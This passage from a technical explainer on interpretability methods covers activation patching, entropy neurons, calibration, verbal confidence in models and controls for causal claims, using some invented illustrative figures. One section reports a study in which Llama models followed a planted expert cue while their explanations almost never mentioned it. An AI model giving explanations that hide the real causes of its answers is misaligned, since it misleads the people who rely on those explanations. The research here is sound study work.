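$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

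Lures make non-matches look like matches, so *β* is negative. With the invented values *S* = 2, *β* = −0.5, *σ<sub>D</sub>*² = 1 and *σ<sub>z</sub>*² = 0.5, removing half of the distractor content raises *d′* from 1.2 to 2.0. Sharpening a head can remove only the distractor content it contributes, and a head already focused on the target contributes little. The formula is incomplete, because it predicts that removing all of the distractor content should work best, but in the experiments this raised *d′* by only 0.46.

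The gain of 0.60 also needs careful interpretation, because the researcher has to specify the target item for the intervention. If a model attended to the wrong item, blurring that item's letter could help too. Sharpening is also an imperfect test, because on lure trials it would concentrate attention even more on the lure. The case for interference therefore depends on these results together with the attention measurements on misses and the probe results, which showed that the models had the information they needed to reject most lures.

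The patch that replaced ten heads identified heads the task depends on. Together, the later experiments are much more informative because they tested predictions on which the two accounts disagree. One of those experiments also improved performance, and an improvement is harder to attribute to general damage or an unnatural internal state than a loss would be.

The precision account has some support in very small transformers. Gong trained models with a single attention layer on the task, and their *d′* fell from 2.67 at *N* = 1 to 2.15 at *N* = 6. These models output a weighted average of letter vectors, so they can detect a match only through the attention weights. In a model with two layers and a residual stream, the first layer can copy the target letter to the current token and the second can compare it with the current letter. Models of that kind, with learned position vectors, had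 a *d′* of at least 6.4 at every *N*.

### From heads to neurons

Gong's results concern attention heads and directions in the residual stream, and no experiment patched individual neurons. The results don't show which components cause the distractors' letters to affect the decision, or whether any neurons normally suppress them. N-back also requires comparing two letters, whereas naming the third word in a list requires turning a number into a position, so the share of failures caused by interference could differ between the two tasks.

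The twenty neurons might maintain the record of "coat", or they might limit interference from the other six words. Replacing their activations would lower the lead in either case, but a second intervention could help to distinguish them. The researcher would weaken the record of the other six words, as Gong did with the distractors' letters, both in an ordinary run and after patching the neurons. With invented numbers, the lead of "coat" might be:

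| | Other words intact | Other words weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Patched, neurons limit interference | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Patched, neurons maintain "coat" | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the neurons limit interference, weakening the other words should largely make up for the neurons' disruption. If the neurons maintain "coat", weakening the other words should help little more than it does in an ordinary run. A patch that damaged the final decision could also produce this second result, so the result would not prove that the neurons store "coat". A probe for "coat" in the patched run would help distinguish lost storage from a damaged decision.

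### Memory channels in Mamba

Loss of storage is a more natural explanation in models that can't look back. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state of fixed size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how the memory needed for reliable recall grows:

$$N D \propto N_f \log V$$

where *N* is the state dimension, *D* is the embedding dimension, *N<sub>f</sub>* is the number of facts and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a list of seven takes 70 and a list of fourteen takes 140.

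Gong trained other kinds of network on N-back and found that a small state could hurt performance. An LSTM, an older design that also carries a hidden state, had a *d′* of at least 7.9 at every *N* with a 512-dimensional state. With 32 dimensions, its *d′* fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as *N* increased. But the *d′* of a network of the same general type as Mamba fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 dimensions, so state size isn't the only constraint.

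Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, looked for the parts of Mamba's state that preserve early information. Each layer has many channels, and each channel updates its own part of the state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the channel's input at token *t*. The entries of *A<sub>t</sub>* lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state remains. After 100 steps, about 90% of the first token's contribution remains if an entry is 0.999 at every step, but only 37% if it is 0.99. Airlangga and colleagues classed a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of the first token's contribution to the end of the list.

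They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. As the model read the first fact, they set *A<sub>t</sub>* to zero in the memory channels of the three layers with the most memory channels. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The damage was greater on longer lists, as expected if these channels store memories, but longer lists had more tokens as well as more facts. The number of tokens matters by itself in Mamba, since inserting random tokens before the question reduced recall throughout the list, particularly of recent facts.

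This is better evidence of storage than the original patch on the twenty neurons, because Airlangga and colleagues chose the channels because they retain early input, then tested whether recall depended on them. A follow-up on the smaller Mamba 1.4B is less persuasive, since they used the selection thresholds that had produced the largest drop. The random control is also limited in both models. Most random channels lose information quickly, so clearing them at the first fact removes what would soon have faded anyway.

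*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that, in several models of this type, removing the 5–10% of channels that contributed most to copying from earlier text reduced recall more than removing the same number of random channels. The paper calls these channels "functionally analogous" to a transformer's induction heads but does not claim that they are equivalent. Unlike an MLP neuron, a channel carries its own state from one token to the next.

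Airlangga and colleagues cleared the memory channels but did not replace their contents with a different fact. Copying in the channels' state from a prompt that begins "Mike likes Alice" would be a stronger test. If the channels store the fact, the model should then answer "Alice" when asked whom Mike likes, whereas general damage would not favour that name.

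## Neurons that set confidence

A patch can shrink the lead of "coat" even if the model still locates the word, attends to it and represents it well. If the confidence explanation is right, the twenty neurons control how far apart the candidates' scores are, but not which candidate scores highest.

The simplest case is a patch that multiplies every logit by 0.2. This cuts the lead of "coat" from 3.0 to 0.6 but doesn't change how the words rank, so the patch has an 80% effect when measured by logit difference and no effect when measured by accuracy.

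Copying "coat" less strongly can produce the same fall, but the two cases differ when one of the wrong words has an advantage. Suppose "river" gets a logit of 1.0 whatever the prompt asks for, because it is a common word:

| Word | Ordinary run | Every logit multiplied by 0.2 | "Coat" copied at a fifth of its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| river | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| each other word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

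The rescaling patch and the weaker-copying patch both give "coat" a logit of 0.8. Rescaling also shrinks the gaps between the wrong words' logits, so "coat" still has the highest logit, by 0.6. Weaker copying doesn't change the wrong words' logits, so the model answers "river".

### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence*, in this sense, is how far the output probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. A common measure is entropy,

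$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. If the seven listed words are the only candidates and the six wrong ones are level, multiplying the logits by 0.2 raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.92, just below the maximum of 1.95. Another measure is the average log-probability of the tokens a model outputs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses both, and gives the example that an average of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 per token.

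*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. By the definition in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model is calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of *c* are right a proportion *c* of the time. The most common measure, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error. To estimate it, researchers usually sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

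$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*.

Suppose a model names the right word on 80% of lists and always gives its top choice a probability of 0.77, so its calibration error is 0.03. If a patch rescales the logits so that this probability falls to 0.23, the error rises to 0.57, although the model's answers stay the same. In an overconfident model, a milder patch of the same kind would improve calibration. A change in entropy therefore shows that neurons affect confidence, but not that they calibrate it.

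A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is uninformative. If it is right on 80% of questions and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but no one can use the reported confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Entropy neurons

Real models contain neurons that come close to rescaling every logit. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons in 2024, after finding that raising their activations in GPT-2 changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did. These neurons have very large output vectors that barely affect any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if the neurons did nothing useful.

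In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons affect the output. The route is the final normalisation of the residual stream, *x*, which also accounts for part of self-repair. Leaving out some constants,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}$$

where *m* is the mean of the entries of *x*, ε is a tiny constant, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Suppose a neuron adds a vector *w* that *W<sub>U</sub>* maps almost to zero. The vector contributes almost nothing to the logits directly, but it makes the stream longer, which raises the scale from *s* to *s′*. Therefore

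$$\text{logits}' \approx \frac{s}{s'}\,\text{logits}$$

and every logit shrinks in the same proportion.

To reduce the lead of "coat" from 3.0 to 0.6 by rescaling alone, the patch would have to make *s* five times larger. If the added vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream, it has to be about 4.9 times as long as the rest (√24 ≈ 4.9). Twenty neurons are unlikely to add a vector that long, so rescaling is more likely to explain part of such a fall than all of it.

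The output matrix of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so all 768 directions could affect the logits. But Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of them have almost no direct effect. The six entropy neurons they examined in the last layer write almost entirely in those directions.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. They did this once with *s* free to change and once with *s* fixed at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, fixing *s* removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

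Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other model families. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The training method may be one reason for the difference. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had more directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but the next token was different, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

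Repeated text gives a clearer example because it makes the next token easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second pass, they stopped neuron 2378 from exceeding its average activation on the first pass, and the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. When they switched off three induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its first-pass level. The heads that make the model confident therefore also activate a neuron that limits that confidence.

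This result suggests a check on the running example, because naming a listed word also involves copying from the prompt. If the twenty neurons resembled neuron 2378, they would probably be more active than average when the model answers. Mean replacement would then lower their activations and shorten the stream, which would increase the lead of "coat". Rescaling can shrink the lead only if the replacement makes the stream longer.

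### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust confidence by a different route. When a model has little idea what comes next, a reasonable fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in ordinary text. *Token-frequency neurons* move the output towards or away from that fallback by changing each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

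$$\text{logit}'_t = \text{logit}_t + c\,\ln f_t$$

Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the frequency of token *t*, and *c* depends on the neuron's activation.

Unlike rescaling, this can change the answer. Suppose "river" is ten times as common as "coat". With *c* = 1, the lead of "coat" over "river" falls from 3.0 to 0.7, and with *c* = 1.5 "river" leads. The lead of "coat" over an equally common word stays at 3.0. Errors that follow word frequency, regardless of the list's order, would be evidence of this kind of neuron.

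Pythia 410M's output distribution tended to be closer to the token frequencies when its entropy was higher. Neuron 417 in the last layer moves the output towards those frequencies and raises its entropy. Surprisingly, the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so moving towards the true frequencies makes common tokens less likely.

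### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale can't change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation step with division by a fixed number. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version with fixed scales.

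Fine-tuning without removing the normalisation also weakened these neurons, so part of the change came from the extra training. But their effect disappeared completely only when the scale was fixed. The model also became more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons is probably not the only reason, because overconfidence increased so much.

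Entropy neurons can occasionally affect which answer wins. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The model may repeat the prompt's claim, give the answer it learned in training, or give some other answer. They replaced 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with their averages and recorded how often the model switched to repeating the prompt:

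| Original answer | Entropy neurons replaced | Random neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The learned answer | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Some other answer | 2.5% | 0.3% |

A pure change of scale can't produce any of these switches. All 12 neurons are in the last layer, so they can't act through a later attention head or MLP. They probably affect some logits directly, by a small amount that matters only when two answers nearly tie. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The difference from random neurons supports this, but the effect is small. More than 96% of answers in every group stayed in the same category, and in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7–9% of random sets changed the answer at least as often as the entropy neurons did.

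The neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B had smaller output vectors than other neurons, so the large output vectors found in GPT-2 are not a reliable sign of neurons that set confidence.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons explain why chat training changes a model's confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons before and after training, with very similar output weights, and concludes that they can't explain the change. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a neuron with the same output weights could still be more or less active after training.

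### Testing whether neurons only set confidence

The fixed-scale experiment of Stolfo and colleagues can be adapted to the twenty neurons:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and save the scale *s* of the final normalisation at the last token.
2. Patch the neurons, but divide the final residual stream by the saved *s* instead of the new value.
3. Compare the lead of "coat" with its value in the ordinary run and in the normal patched run.

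The researcher can combine this with two other tests. One checks whether the patch changes the ranking of the answers. The other applies the patch to unrelated text and measures the entropy there, because neurons that set confidence in general should affect more than lists. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measurement | Ordinary run | Patched, neurons set confidence | Patched, neurons help find the word |
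|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "coat" | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lead with the final scale fixed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy over many lists | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Average size of the change in entropy on unrelated text | – | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The last row does not distinguish increases from decreases, because mean replacement may raise entropy on some tokens and lower it on others. General damage could also change the entropy of unrelated text, but it would disturb the ranking of answers too.

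The fixed-scale test needs a control because ordinary components also affect the scale. Baroni and colleagues calculated how much each attention head in GPT-2 small contributes to the correct token's logit, once with the scale fixed and once with it recalculated. On average, the two figures differed by about half the size of the effect. A confidence neuron should therefore have a much larger gap between its fixed and normal results than other neurons with a similar total effect.

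The model normalises each token separately, so only the residual stream at the last token affects the scale of the answer's logits. If patching the neurons at that token alone doesn't reproduce the effect, they aren't acting directly on the scale. Neurons in earlier layers could still lower confidence indirectly by activating entropy neurons, as the induction heads do. Fixing the scale would remove their effect too, so it can show that an effect passes through the scale but not where it began.

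An improvement in calibration can't replace these tests. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides every logit by the same number, so it can't change a model's top answer. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that an intervention on attention heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B improved both calibration and accuracy on science questions, so those heads also take part in choosing answers.

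### Confidence that the model states

A model can also state its confidence, for example by answering a question and then rating its answer from 0 to 99. The rating is also an output, so uniformly rescaling the logits would not change which rating ranks first. Stated confidence therefore has to be tested in separate experiments.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make two small models overrate their wrong answers. They paired each prompt containing a wrong answer with one containing the true answer. Their metric was the average logit of six high ratings minus the average logit of six low ones. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced this metric by 74–79%.

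Subtracting one average from the other cancels any constant added to all the logits, but not a change of scale. Multiplying every logit by 0.2 would reduce the metric by 80%, about as much as removing the connections did. A second experiment makes pure rescaling unlikely. Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations of ten MLP layers and attention heads with averages, and the calibration error of the stated ratings fell from 0.492 to 0.295 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the ratings themselves must have changed. However, the averages came from prompts on which the models were much less inclined to give high ratings. Lowering every rating would improve the calibration of an overconfident model even if the ratings became no better at identifying wrong answers.

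Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked where the rating comes from. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". On high-confidence trials, they replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, and the rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original residual stream at one token and one layer, and measured

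$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} \times 100\%$$

Restoring the layer 25 activations at the newline right after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token had no benefit (−1.4%). The newline comes before the request for a rating, so Gemma's activations already contain information that affects the rating before that request appears.

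To test whether the newline carries only a copy of the answer, which later layers then evaluate, Kumaran and colleagues swapped its state between trials with different questions and answers. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating on a high-confidence trial, and the reverse swap raised the rating on a low-confidence trial. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence. There is no obvious reason why a copy of an unrelated answer would consistently shift ratings towards those of the trial it came from. The swaps are therefore good evidence of a signal that tracks confidence across questions, although that signal could represent something related, such as how familiar the question is.

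This signal differs from the confidence that entropy neurons regulate. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the newline's activations explained a further 38%. Patching the token from which the model generated its answer did not affect the rating.

### Detecting errors

In a second study, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma whether its earlier answer was correct. They measured performance by *d′*, the sensitivity measure from the N-back experiments. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring single tokens gave these results:

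| Token restored | Best layer | *d′* | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | about 74% |
| Token after the newline | none | about 0.09 | none |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |

The newline's state is enough to restore most of the model's ability to detect errors, but it isn't necessary, since replacing it with an average had almost no effect. At layer 27, replacing the answer's last token lowered *d′* to 0.82, and replacing both tokens lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry overlapping information, roughly as in an OR gate.

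These recovery figures don't show whether patching restored an evaluation of the answer or the answer itself. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the answer's last token, which necessarily carries both. They regard the newline as a cleaner source because it isn't part of the answer, but it can still attend to the answer and copy its content. Restoring that content might allow later layers to evaluate the answer from scratch. A probe of the newline's activations predicted the model's later verdict very well, but a probe can't show which information the model uses.

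A better test would swap states between two prompts that contain the same answer. For example, "Paris" is right for a question about the capital of France and wrong for one about the capital of Italy. If the newline carries an evaluation, copying its state from the Italian question into the French one should make the model more likely to reject "Paris". If the newline carries only the answer, the swap should make little difference.

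## Testing a claim about mechanism

A patching study usually begins with a list of neurons or attention heads. Some researchers choose them by which inputs activate them, such as noisy images, and others by how much patching them changes the output. The two methods often produce different lists.

### Response and effect

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) compares the two methods on satellite radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. The model receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. Singh and Krishna added speckle to artificial scenes, so they knew the correct reconstruction and could measure how much the speckle reduced accuracy.

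They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle. If speckle did its damage through these neurons, giving them their activations from a clean image of the same scene should have repaired some of it. Instead, the reconstruction got slightly worse. Singh and Krishna then used attribution patching to choose 64 other neurons in the first MLP, and tested them on new scenes:

| Neurons restored | Source of the activations | Share of the loss recovered |
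|---|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective neurons | clean image, same scene | −2.5% |
| 64 neurons chosen by effect | clean image, same scene | 44.1% |
| The same 64, change scaled to a matched size | clean image, same scene | 44.4% |
| The same 64, change scaled to a matched size | clean image, different scene | −20.2% |

The last two rows give the best evidence of what the 64 neurons carry. Both patches change the same neurons and alter the MLP's output by the same amount at every token, but one helps and the other does harm. The neurons must therefore carry information about the particular scene.

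When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 neurons but held the 36 speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained. Holding the value vectors of three later attention heads removed 37.2% of the gain, while holding the same heads' attention patterns removed only 0.3%. The neurons affect what these heads copy rather than where they attend.

The 36 neurons came from a survey of a few strong responders in each layer, so other speckle-selective neurons might matter more. The 64 neurons matter only for some tasks. When the model's activations were used to classify land cover, restoring those neurons had no clear effect, although restoring the whole first MLP recovered 21.9% of the loss.

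Attention heads present the same problem. Researchers often look for heads with a telling attention pattern, such as the name movers' attention to the right name. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by such patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters, then replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of heads, equal in number and from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on the indirect-object task, in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

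| Heads selected | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that attend to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Five that attend to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Heads with the name-mover pattern clearly matter in OLMoE, but Pythia does slightly better without them. Pythia relies most on heads that attend to the previous token. Removing those heads lowered its score by 82 points on this task but didn't lower it on a task about completing years, so general damage can't explain the loss.

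Xu sorts the results from four tasks into five outcomes. A set of heads may be the *primary cause* of the behaviour, a *secondary cause* with a smaller effect than another set, a *correlate* that shows the expected pattern but contributes nothing, a *null* that is no different from random heads, or an *interferer* that makes the model worse. The one clear interferer was in Pythia, on prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. Removing five heads that attend to the cities raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, so attending to the cities is a minor part of what they do.

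Accuracy also did not reflect some effects. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy, but the correct name's lead fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

### Matched random controls

A random control is more informative the more closely it matches the chosen set. When Xu removed five heads from OLMo, the model's accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week fell by 81 points. All five heads were in the first layer, where the model does its basic processing of the input. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, so removing the chosen heads was only 1.4 times as damaging.

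In a control, the size of the change matters as well as the layer. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) takes neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for particular languages and replaces their activations with their averages over other languages. Its control shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and does about 1% as much damage. The control harms the target language and the others equally, whereas replacing the selected neurons' activations affects almost only their own language.

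Even this match is incomplete. Shifting a neuron with a small output vector by one standard deviation changes the residual stream very little, so the random neurons may still have changed it less. Singh and Krishna avoided this problem by matching the size of the layer's output.

Performance on other tasks provides a different kind of control. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Patching one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. This difference is strong evidence that patching didn't just damage the models in general. It doesn't show what any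 of the neurons compute, because neurons that read numbers and neurons that add them could both matter for arithmetic and for little else.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much good controls can establish about a list of neurons. The researchers gave models a false rule with several worked examples, then asked a question about the real world. In one prompt, the rule is that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and the question is about the average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

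To find neurons that push Qwen3-4B towards the false answer, they used 486 sets of prompts, each built on a different false rule. They looked in the last 12 of the model's 36 layers for neurons that became more active when the prompt included the examples and whose output vectors directly favoured the false answer. They then took 209 rules that had played no part in the search. On each prompt, they replaced the neurons' activations at the last token with their values from the same prompt without the examples:

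| Neurons replaced | Shift towards the true answer, in logits |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.024 |
| Top 20 | 0.047 |
| Top 50 | 0.069 |

For each row, they also patched five random sets of neurons, drawn from the same layers and with a similar response to the examples. Patching these sets never shifted the answer by more than 0.02 logits in either direction.

Testing on new rules guards against choosing neurons that only happened to fit the first set, and matching the controls for selectivity is stricter than matching for layer alone. But the effects are very small. A shift of 0.069 logits raises the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 7%, so most of the examples' influence must bypass these neurons. Li and colleagues say the results don't establish that these neurons uniquely encode learning from examples, or the model's judgement of whether a rule applies. They also note that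 removing the examples changes the prompt's length and format, and the neurons could be responding to those changes.

A different source prompt would test whether the neurons carry the rule. It would have the same number of examples, but they would follow another false rule, such as multiplying the mass by the sum of the two velocities and dividing by the time. If the neurons carry the rule, the patch should move the answer from 24 towards 40. The question in the source prompt should also use different numbers, because neurons this late in the model might carry an answer that earlier layers have computed.

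### Effects specific to a variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this idea into a general standard. Suppose a researcher claims that part of a model carries a variable *C*, such as the requested place in a list. An intervention that changes *C* to another value, *C′*, must move the output in the direction that *C′* predicts. It must also do so by more than a matched intervention that contains no information about *C*:

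$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here *I<sub>C</sub>* is the intervention on the variable and *I*<sub>0</sub> is the matched intervention. Δ measures movement towards the output for *C′*, scaled so that changing the prompt itself gives 1. A large Δ(*I<sub>C</sub>*) alone is weak evidence, because the matched intervention may produce most of that movement.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 63.8 percentage points more often, but under 1% of the model's explanations mentioned the expert. The experiments tested whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the expert's choice even when the explanation doesn't mention it.

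One experiment copied activations from the run that answered the question into the run that explained the answer. This moved the explanation's output by 0.194 when the expert in the source prompt had named the original option, and by 0.189 when the expert had named a different one. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whatever option they represented.

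Another experiment looked for directions in the residual stream that represent the expert's choice. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions predicted how the activations changed with that choice very well (*R*² = 0.955). Removing them changed the explanation's output more than removing random directions drawn to match the natural variation of the activations. Many studies would stop there, but Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled. The resulting directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so the result failed the test set in advance, which required this control to reproduce less than half.

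A third check is to compare the sizes of the edits. Removing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, so removing two directions of equal length can change the activation by very different amounts. In Llama-3.2-1B, one intervention passed the test, but it changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one. Its larger effect might therefore come from the larger edit.

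A failed test leaves the claim "not established", in Eftekharizadeh's phrase, rather than refuted, since the model might use the variable in another layer or in a form that the intervention can't change. The signals were also extremely weak, and removing a direction had at most 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the controls than as evidence about whether explanations draw on the real causes of an answer.

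Scrambled labels are most important as a control when researchers fit a direction to data. For neurons chosen in advance, the natural control is a source prompt with a different value of the variable, such as the different scene in the radar study.

### Different sets that produce the same behaviour

Even when some neurons pass all of these tests, other neurons can pass them too. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to make models refuse harmful requests by setting whole rows of their weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They used two standard attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, to find the rows that most favoured complying with harmful requests but not with harmless ones.

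The two methods chose largely different rows. Only 3–6% of the rows in their combined top 1% appeared on both lists. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows from either list raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. For rows chosen by relevance propagation, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed random rows, with the same number in each layer:

| Type of request | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows |
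|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows matters, since random rows in the same layers have much less effect. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the chosen rows are sufficient and specific, but they do not claim that the rows are necessary or unique.

The largest gap in the table, for medical requests, is also the least convincing. Reaching that refusal rate required removing about 10% of the rows, which reduced the model's score on a mathematics benchmark to about zero. Removing a set of rows can affect the behaviour under study far more than removing a random set does, and still damage much else in the model.

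*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a condition under which two sets of connections with little overlap can both preserve a model's answers. If the model is close to linear, and the two sets' contributions to every logit differ by at most δ, exchanging one set for the other changes the gap between any two logits by at most 2δ. The answer stays the same if its logit leads every other by more than 2δ. With a lead of 3.0, for example, the two sets' contributions to each logit can differ by almost 1.5 without changing the answer. The theorem doesn't establish how often such pairs exist.

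Two sets with different members may implement one mechanism, for example if both write the same signal to the residual stream, or they may work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and that some backup heads work in a qualitatively different way from the heads they compensate for. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can patch each set in turn and check whether the effect passes through the same later heads.

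The neurons identified can even change from prompt to prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that disrupting a neuron circuit damages its own task far more than other tasks, but that few neurons recur across examples of the same task. A claim that a signal for the requested place controls where a head attends could still hold on new lists even if some of the neurons carrying the signal changed.

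### What the twenty neurons do

The drop in the lead of "coat" fits all four candidate mechanisms. Suppose the researcher now runs the tests for each one. The results are again invented for illustration.

When the neurons are set to their average activations and the words are shuffled, wrong answers tend to be neighbours of the requested word. This is weak evidence that the neurons encode position or modulate attention.

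The researcher then runs the shifted-position test on 100 pairs of lists with no words in common. The original prompt always asks for the third word. The patch changes the neurons only at the last token:

| Source of the patched activations | Attention in later heads | Runs that give the fifth word of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Other list, asks for the fifth word | free to respond | 70 |
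| Other list, asks for the fifth word | held at ordinary weights | 8 |
| Other list, asks for the third word | free to respond | 2 |
| Other list, asks for the second word | free to respond | 3 |
| Other list, asks for the fifth word, twenty random neurons patched | free to respond | 2 |

The 70 runs in the first row give the fifth word of the original list, such as "tiger". Only one of the 100 runs gives the fifth word of the other list, such as "rabbit", so the neurons aren't simply carrying a word the model has already retrieved.

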